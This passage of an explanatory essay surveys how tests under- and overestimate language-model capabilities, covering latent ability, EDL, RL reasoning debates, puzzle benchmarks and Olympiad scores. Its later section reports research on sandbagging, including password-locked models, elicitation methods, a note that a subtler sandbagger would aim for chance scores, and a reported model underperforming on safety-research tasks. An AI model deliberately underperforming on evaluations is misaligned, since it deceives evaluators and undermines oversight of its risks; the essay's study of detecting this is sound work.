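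Researchers can sometimes show that a network had an ability before it appeared in test scores, by identifying the mechanism behind it. In small transformers trained on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that a general method for adding was already in place while memorised answers still interfered with it. Test scores improved once training had removed the memorised answers. Nobody has comparable evidence for a large model solving word problems.

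In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on philosophers' work on human abilities to propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This account fits many effects of prompts well. For example, a base model that continues a question with another question is not trying to answer it, so its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't. A model that deliberately hides an ability would also count as having it.

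A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can produce a solution, but it does not have the capability in this sense because it does not succeed "reliably". Both accounts also leave open how much help the model may receive. Qiu's transformer reliably succeeds at any computable task if "trying" includes receiving the program, and it meets any standard of success if the "ideal conditions" include the program.

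### The model and the prompt as one system

On a rival view, it is a mistake to ask what the model could do all along, because the capability belongs to the model and the prompt together. A laptop without chess software does not have a hidden ability to play chess, even though installing the software leaves its processor unchanged. Likewise, the model solves the soccer problem with one prompt and not with another, and on this view there is nothing more to find out. Gringras and Salahshoor come close to this view when they say that a capability claim describes a testing configuration.

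The view is right for Qiu's transformer and useful for anyone who buys a product, since customers get a particular model with a particular prompt. It also makes sense for tools. When SymPy solves a model's equations, it would be strange to say the model alone had a latent ability to solve them.

However, it does not explain why the same prompt works on one model and fails on another. Wei and colleagues' eight worked examples helped PaLM 540B a great deal but made most small models worse. Since the prompt was identical, the difference must lie in the models. Qiu's transformer, in contrast, stays the same across tasks, and only the prompt changes. In most real cases both the model and the prompt contribute, so it is more useful to ask how much of the solution each contains.

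The amount of information a prompt must supply also affects how many people could get a model to show a dangerous skill. Almost anyone could supply a few bits, but far fewer people could supply a long body of expert instruction.

### Counting what training adds

So far, the best measurements of this kind come from fine-tuning, where researchers can control how much of the model changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed across tasks, model families and sizes,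 including reasoning models.

At 32 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about the size of Cázares's short prompt. A skill such as reading comprehension could not fit in that space, so the rest of the network must already contain most of what the task needs. But 50 per cent is the best case, not the typical one, and part of the gap may come from answer format, which a model can learn with very few changes.

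Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count information more directly. A model's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is also the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model. A model guessing among four options gives the right one a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. Excess description length (EDL) is

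EDL = Σ (loss on each new example − final test loss)

The sum runs over all the training examples. Each example's loss is measured just before the model trains on it, and the final test loss is the finished model's average loss on new questions. EDL therefore adds up how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end. If the training labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new labels, so the expected EDL is zero.

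Two imaginary models show how EDL separates eliciting from teaching. Both start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits, and after 1,000 examples both have a test loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87 per cent for the right answer. One already has the skill, and a single example shows it which skill to use. Its loss is 2 bits on that example and 0.2 on the other 999, so

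EDL = (2 − 0.2) + 999 × 0 = 1.8 bits

The other model has to learn the skill, and each example lowers its loss by 0.0018 bits. Over the 1,000 examples, its loss averages about 0.9 bits above the final value, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The two models would have matching test scores both before and after training, but the model that had to learn the skill absorbed 500 times as much information.

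EDL per example also changes in opposite directions for these two models as the training set grows. The table gives the values in bits. In the last column, the second model must also learn an answer format, which adds 10 bits on the first example and none afterwards.

| Training examples | Eliciting | Teaching | Teaching, with a new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
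| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

When training elicits a skill the model already has, EDL per example falls as examples are added. When training teaches a new skill, EDL per example rises at first, because later examples build on earlier ones, and falls only once the model has learned most of what there is to learn. The last column illustrates a caveat about format. Anyone who stopped at 100 examples would see EDL per example falling and wrongly conclude that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues, who give this caveat, recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

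They also suggest that a single yes-or-no label can carry many bits about which rule a task follows. This is impossible on average, because a label cannot carry more information than its own entropy, which is at most one bit. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" reveals 10 bits, but it occurs only once in 1,024 cases. Their broader point does not depend on this claim. In the example above, 1.8 bits of training information lowered the loss by 1.8 bits on every later question, because the model only needed to find out which of its skills to use.

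*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these ideas experimentally. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model that lacked the knowledge to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more bits. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to Donoway and colleagues, the models ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

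The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed what a model knew beforehand. When a model was first trained on multiplication in ordinary notation, the pattern for a related task changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information needed for that task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This shows that the measure depends on prior knowledge, not just on how easy a task is.

EDL still depends on the training procedure, so a better procedure could make the same skill look more latent. It measures improvement in prediction, so it does not show whether the model understands the task or relies on a statistical shortcut. Eliciting and teaching also lie on a continuous scale, so some cases will be a mix of both.

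### What carries over to prompts

A prompt changes no weights, so these numbers do not directly measure what a prompt elicits. But the same reasoning about information applies to prompts. If a small change to the weights or the prompt produces a large gain on many new problems, the model probably already had most of the ability.

The formula could also apply to few-shot prompts, with the loss on each worked example, given the earlier ones, replacing the loss during training. A sharp fall after one example would suggest that the model had recognised a familiar task, while a slow fall over many would suggest that it was learning from them. The caveat about format would apply equally, since the earliest examples mostly show what an answer should look like.

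The best direct evidence about prompts comes from worked examples whose answers come from the model itself. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a method in which a base model labels some examples, which go into the next few-shot prompt, and then labels again. The method also makes the model's answers logically consistent with each other. It closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. The model's own labels did nearly as well as the correct ones, so in most of these cases the correct labels can have taught it very little.

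The same post reports that with about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on the model's own labels closed 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. But with about 30,000 examples, correct labels had a larger advantage, so large training sets probably do teach the model something it could not have supplied itself.

A skill that light training can bring out may be hard to reach with words, because training adjusts numbers inside the network while a prompt writer has to find the right text. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats prompting and fine-tuning for a specific task as separate methods of elicitation. It counts training a "soft prompt" as a form of fine-tuning. A soft prompt is a list of numbers, found by training, that the model receives in place of words. Like an ordinary prompt, it leaves the model's weights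 unchanged, but no one could write it by hand. If a soft prompt succeeds where every written prompt fails, the written prompts failed because the right words are hard to find, not because the model lacks the ability.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

The same question applies to reasoning models on a larger scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes reinforcement learning as a way for models to "evolve reasoning skills autonomously". Alternatively, the base model may already have had these skills, and training made it use them more often.

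Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

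pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. With 64 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised performance above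 the base model's at every number of attempts. That makes sense, because the stronger model's reasoning adds new information.

The number of attempts needs a limit for the same reason that prompts do. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventially form a correct solution. If only final answers are marked, lucky guesses become a problem with far fewer attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. Base models give more varied answers than trained ones, so they probably benefit more from lucky guesses. To check for such guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.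 This is reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and their further evidence that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions comes from only two problems.

Critics replied that other forms of training can do more. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Yuan et al. (2025) report that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) can learn to compute f(g(x)). Whether this counts as teaching depends on the budget. A prompt that makes the model write down g(x) first might produce the same combination, as it does for an author's birth year, and the new skill would then count as elicited rather than taught.

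*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order and difficulty of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because training has almost nothing to reinforce when a model rarely solves a problem. Yue and colleagues used 8 attempts per problem in their own training runs. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has only a 0.8 per cent chance of getting any reward for the problem in a round. Easier versions of the problem raise the success rate, and the model can build on those successes until it can solve the original.

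In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to identify which of the changes made by reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. They let the base model write, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain.

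The base model received far more help here than one fixed sentence for the whole test would give, so this result does not show that it needed only a slight push. The trained model supplied about 250 of the 6,217 tokens in the average response, choosing each one based on the problem and the solution so far. When the base model's own most probable token was used at such positions instead, after the trained model's usual first word, accuracy was only 14.74 per cent, so the trained model's choices clearly contributed something that the base model's did not.

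Forcing only the first word is a much better test of latent ability, because one word cannot teach competition mathematics. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the untrained base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.23 per cent, which recovered about 35 per cent of the gain from training. The size of the effect is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61 per cent and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. Copying other habits of the trained model failed. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.48 per cent, because "Wait" helps only where there is something to check.

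The table shows how the results change with more attempts, as the percentage of problems solved.

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 61.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 61.40 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 67.50 |

At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model performed equally well. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable, but not the stronger claim that it reduced what the model can solve. The mixture did better than either, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never reach, but their result shows that a trained model's own score over many attempts can understate the value of what it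 learned.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports a similar crossover for the larger Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that training lets the model solve "essentially no problems" that the base model couldn't. These figures are too weak to support that conclusion. The pass@64 scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems, in which case the drop is a single problem. The two totals also can't show whether the models solved the same problems, since the trained model could have gained three new ones and lost four old ones.

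The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and expected better exploration or longer training to change it, and their critics mostly made those changes. For ordinary reinforcement learning on small open models, the evidence suggests that most of the gain is greater reliability on problems the base model could sometimes solve. Even that can be a new capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because a model that goes from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to 90 times in 100 now succeeds reliably. EDL might measure how much information such training adds, but Donoway and colleagues defined it for supervised fine-tuning and left its extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

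## How tests underestimate what a model can do

A model that solves a kind of problem in 90 of 100 attempts can still fail a test of it every time, if the prompt leaves no room for written steps or the marking program cannot read the answer. How much a failure shows therefore depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test. Call this probability q, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. Then

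odds of ability after a failure = q × odds before it

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has an ability, and let q be the probability that a model with the ability fails a question anyway. If q is 40 per cent, one failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to 29 per cent, which still leaves a lot of doubt. If q is 5 per cent, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. Asking more questions of the same kind does not make up for a high q, because a single fault in the set-up can cause all the failures.

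In CircuChain, the sign conventions made a model more likely to fail even when it could solve the circuit. A test can also underestimate a model because it gives the model too little computation to finish, or because the model withholds an ability it has.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about what a test demands began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. The Apple researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

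| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
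| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n |

The prompt contained the rules, a small example and a request for the complete list of moves. A program carried out the moves one by one, and a single wrong move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 replies from each model at each puzzle size.

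On small puzzles, models without built-in reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, they mostly failed at three pairs, often going wrong as early as the fourth move. As they neared collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

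### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One of its objections, that the Apple researchers had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Their revised paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The failures at three pairs still count, because that puzzle has a solution.

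The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so the final list for n disks needs roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

This gives about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, which is within the limit of 64,000, and 82,000 for 13, which exceeds it. The revised Apple paper therefore leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing a reply that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such a reply is a compliance error, and a marking program that cannot recognise it will underestimate the model.

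Most of Apple's failures, however, do not look like solutions cut short to save space. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Leaving out the rest of a solution would not explain a wrong move before the cutoff.

Small slips would also produce a steep fall in accuracy. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.7 per cent of the time, however many disks there are. It would solve 91 per cent of puzzles with 5 disks, 46 per cent with 8 and 5 per cent with 10, with no loss of understanding. But a constant error rate does not fit the details either. Such a model would make a mistake in its first 50 moves only about 14 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, so at a constant error rate it should have got further with 8 disks than it usually did. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, although it got past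 move 100 with 10. Each move seems to become harder for the model as the number of disks grows.

Sampling temperature, a setting outside the prompt, also affected the results. The Apple researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. In Blocks World, the model then collapsed at 4 blocks, whereas with random sampling it solved 44.1 per cent of the 4-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks. The researchers rightly present the rerun as evidence that random sampling does not cause the collapse. It also shows how far a model's apparent limit can move without any change to the model or the puzzle.

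### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen then changed the prompt to ask for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing the solution's 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models answered in fewer than 5,000. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no figures and acknowledges running too few trials for a proper statistical test.

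Even a few correct programs show that the models knew a general method for a puzzle they could not solve move by move. But the programs are not evidence that the models worked the method out themselves, because the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in their revised paper, where they compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam.

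Asking for a program tests whether a model knows a procedure for solving the puzzle, while asking for the moves tests whether it can carry out hundreds of steps by hand without a slip. The program is the better request when the goal is to solve the puzzle. Asking for the moves is useful for finding out whether a model can keep track of a long process without tools, but a failure there does not justify a conclusion about its reasoning in general.

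Another experiment by the Apple researchers seems to support the broader conclusion. They put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Critics suggested that the models already knew this algorithm, so supplying it would add nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got similar results. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves in turn and goes back after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so this second test cannot show that models fail when they only need to carry out prescribed steps. The first test does suggest that the models have difficulty carrying out the Tower of Hanoi method rather than finding it.

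### What the replications found

Later experiments confirmed the failures in the Tower of Hanoi and largely overturned those in River Crossing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

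Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, went further and split the puzzle into short stages. In each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only the next few moves from the position it had reached. The researchers ran ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still began to fail at around 8. The length of a single reply therefore can't explain the failures, but accumulated errors still could, since one wrong move at any stage spoils the whole solution.

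In another set-up, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This did worse than the simple stages and had trouble from 4 disks onwards. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal. Although this was the most elaborate set-up, an evaluator who had tried only this one would have badly underestimated the model.

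On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the three-pair puzzle, so the early failures in the Apple study were not a limit of reasoning models in general. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are easier than their size suggests, because with four seats one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever without an agent. The solution's 197 crossings all repeat the same pattern. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so neither the number of pairs nor the number of moves is a good measure of difficulty here.

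All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) extended the method to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It again describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once a solution becomes too long for the model to keep track of, and attributes the collapse to small errors that compound. Even if every model without tools has this limit, it is a limit on long manual calculation, and a prompt that lets the model write a program avoids it.

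### One model, two Olympiad scores

A test can set the right task but give a model too little opportunity to complete it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out, so the solutions cannot have been in the training data. In its test on the 2025 IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent, or about 13 of the 42 points. Within days of the competition, two researchers had obtained correct proofs for five of the six problems from the same model.

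The lower score came from a careful test. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), MathArena had the model attempt each problem four times. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout contest. This took 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single answer and, by MathArena's account, improved the results significantly.

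Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used the computation differently. Their procedure has the model improve a solution repeatedly:

1. The model writes several solutions under a prompt that demands rigour.
2. It reviews and improves each solution.
3. Under a different prompt, it checks a solution line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
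4. It reviews this list, because some of the complaints may be mistaken.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to the third step.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. The rigour prompt tells the model that a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should present a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof. Neither prompt contains mathematics that would help solve the problems.

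Huang and Yang report a score of about 85.7 per cent. Five complete solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3 per cent, but both figures are more than 50 percentage points above 31.6 per cent.

The wording of the first prompt cannot explain much of the improvement, because Huang and Yang found the quality of randomly selected first drafts "pretty low". The model nearly always used all 32,768 of its reasoning tokens on the draft, so it often had no chance to finish. The second step gave it another 32,768. The checks then directed further work to the places that needed it, whereas picking the best of 32 drafts helps only if one of them is already good. Since Huang and Yang did not test the steps separately or match MathArena's total computation, it isn't possible to say how much each step or the extra computation contributed.

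The gain is less surprising given Epoch AI's account of the MathArena results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved one of the medium-difficulty problems and earned substantial partial credit on two others. MathArena described the remaining faults as relatively minor logical issues, the kind that repeated checking can repair.

### What the hints contributed

In the first two versions of their paper, Huang and Yang gave the model hints for two of the problems. After the first problem they added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction", and after the second they suggested analytic geometry, which turns a geometric figure into equations. They argued that the hints only saved computation, because a system that worked through all the standard methods would have tried these two anyway.

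That argument fits the budget for prompts described in the previous section. If there are eight standard methods, naming the right one supplies 3 bits of information. A system without the hint could make up for it by trying all eight, using at most eight times as much computation. But the claim needed testing, because the person who picked the method knew the solution.

In the third version of the paper, Huang and Yang report that they deleted the two sentences, changed nothing else and obtained correct proofs of both problems. This took more computation, but they do not say how much. In the current, fourth version, the procedure solves the same five problems without hints with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena's scores were 21.4 per cent for Grok-4 and 38.1 per cent for GPT-5.

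MathArena later ran the published code itself on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 per cent alone and 94.5 per cent with the procedure, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 contestants. Huang and Yang could not have adjusted the code to these problems, because it was public before the competition. This is strong evidence that the ordinary test greatly underestimated what the model could do.

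Even with the procedure, all three models failed the sixth IMO problem, which is to find the smallest number of tiles that meet certain conditions on a large grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro settled on 4,048, the obvious answer, and tried to prove that no smaller number works, although a much smaller one does. Because so many rounds of correction had made q in the formula small, this failure is much better evidence of a real limit in those models than a failed first draft would be.

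### Abilities hidden on purpose

Better test set-ups rely on the model using the abilities it has. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, could fail under all of them. Researchers study this by building models with a hidden ability, so that they know the correct result in advance.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover them fully. It could also unlock other abilities hidden behind the same password, and even some behind different passwords, which suggests that the models mostly learned to stop imitating the weaker model. When the researchers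 could score answers but had no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably.

That exception matters most for very capable models, because nobody can write good demonstrations of something the model does better than people.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more techniques and built a model that was harder to unlock. They based its training on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states, in this case whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the new ones, but activation steering, which adds chosen numbers to a model's internal states while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken model. They found that combining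 techniques helps, and they recommend fine-tuning where possible.

Results from November 2026 complicate that recommendation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning on both kinds of locked model in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password. In a prefilled reply, the evaluator writes the first words.

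| Locked Mistral model | Five examples in the prompt | Prefilled reply | Fine-tuning a few added weights | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

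Prompting clearly did better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models. The fine-tuning used a small number of demonstrations, and its results varied by as much as 17 points between runs, so a larger fine-tuning effort might do better than prompting. But an evaluator with limited time and data could face the same situation.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models that a prompt had told to do badly, and the best technique for raising their scores depended on the model. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, five examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 16.5 to only 20.0 per cent, while fine-tuning a few added weights raised it to 74.5. Qwen3-32B did better with five examples (73.0 per cent) than with fine-tuning (57.1). Evaluators should therefore try several techniques.

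Llama scored 16.5 per cent, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. A model can consistently score below chance only if it recognises the right answers and avoids them, or if many of its replies contain no valid answer. A model that was better at sandbagging would aim for 25 per cent, so that it appeared to be guessing.

The two follow-ups from that month look beyond prompts. Niyigaba and colleagues identified attention heads that become less connected to related heads when a model underperforms. Adjusting these heads generally worked better than fine-tuning and varied less between runs, but it requires access to the model's internals. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for hidden habits rather than abilities. When they trained only a small part of a model, it picked up a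 hidden habit much more readily than a new one, which resembles the difference between eliciting and teaching. Their method distinguished models with hidden habits from models without them, which ten kinds of prompt had failed to do. They have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Some models also underperform without having been built to do so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent in matching tasks framed as capabilities research.

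### When a test can set an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what must be true before a developer can treat an elicited score as an upper limit on what a model could do. The conditions depend on whether the danger comes from people who misuse the model or from the model itself.

To test for misuse, the developer needs testers who are at least as good at getting results from the model as the people they represent. A hundred full-time contractors are probably better at this than the lone terrorists who might use a chatbot. But no team can represent the whole research community, whose methods keep improving. If the developer keeps the weights secure, it can repeat the tests as new methods appear and respond to the results. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can still learn that the model has become more dangerous but can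 no longer withdraw it.

To test for danger from the model itself, the developer can first try prompting, usually with a version of the model trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. This training should remove any general reluctance, since a generally reluctant model would also have held back during the training and been corrected. It might not remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on only a handful of important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model isn't doing this, such as scores that follow the trend set by earlier models.

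The Redwood author thought models at the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way, in which case prompting would be enough. GPT-6 Astra's uneven work is a reason not to assume the same of current models.

Otherwise the developer has to fine-tune the model on the task, and this works only under two conditions. The first is that a model that would sandbag on the test also sandbags on the training tasks, so that training can correct it. Splitting the tasks randomly into training and test sets doesn't help much when there are few of them. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly puts five in each set. If the model holds back only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task lands in the test set, training won't correct the sandbagging.

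The second condition is that training rewards the model's best work. Even expert human demonstrations can fall short of this. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so an agent trained to imitate people could do worse than one that used its own methods. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on demonstrations, but it can only reward strategies that the model tries, and a sandbagging model could avoid the good ones. Human overseers can sometimes fix this by telling the model which strategy to use.

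Password-locked models are useful for checking whether a fine-tuning method meets these conditions, but their developers trained them to hold back, and a model that came to hold back on its own might respond differently. The check also works only for abilities that someone has already observed. Redwood's author still expects simple fine-tuning to remove most sandbagging, because "do not hold back" is an easy rule to learn. Results from the locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained support this. However, results from Niyigaba's password-locked models show that a small fine-tuning run can miss most of the ability.

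Published protocols make parts of this routine. The techniques in the AI Security Institute's protocol, such as giving the model access to Python, mainly address weak set-ups. Under METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation, evaluators should examine failed attempts and separate spurious failures, which modest further work could fix, from real ones. If a model cuts its Tower of Hanoi solution short to save space, the failure is spurious. A wrong move halfway through is harder to classify, because a Python tool would fix it but might also replace the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

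Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of models deceiving their evaluators. They must adapt the computation, tools, prompts and fine-tuning to do this and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. The Olympiad results show how demanding that last requirement is. If proving theorems were a dangerous skill, a developer that relied on a score of 31.6 per cent would have fallen far short of the requirement, because two outsiders reached 83 per cent with the same model and a public set of prompts.

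## How tests overestimate what a model can do

A success is good evidence of an ability only if a model without that ability would probably have failed. Let f be the probability that such a model passes anyway, and assume that a model with the ability always passes. Then

odds of ability after a success = odds before it ÷ f

A passed test is weaker evidence of an ability when f, the chance that a model without the ability would pass, is higher. If a model with the ability always passes, an evaluator who starts out 50 per cent confident that a model has it should be about 95 per cent confident after a pass when f is 5 per cent, but only 71 per cent confident when f is 40 per cent. Giving the solution method in the prompt raises f, as does choosing the prompt that happens to score best out of many or testing the model on questions from its training data.

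### Examples that contain the method

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked whether models learn a general method from worked examples or only imitate the examples. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and focused on an easy version in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The worked examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. The table shows the percentage of 261 problems solved.

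| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Solved stacking problems without reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
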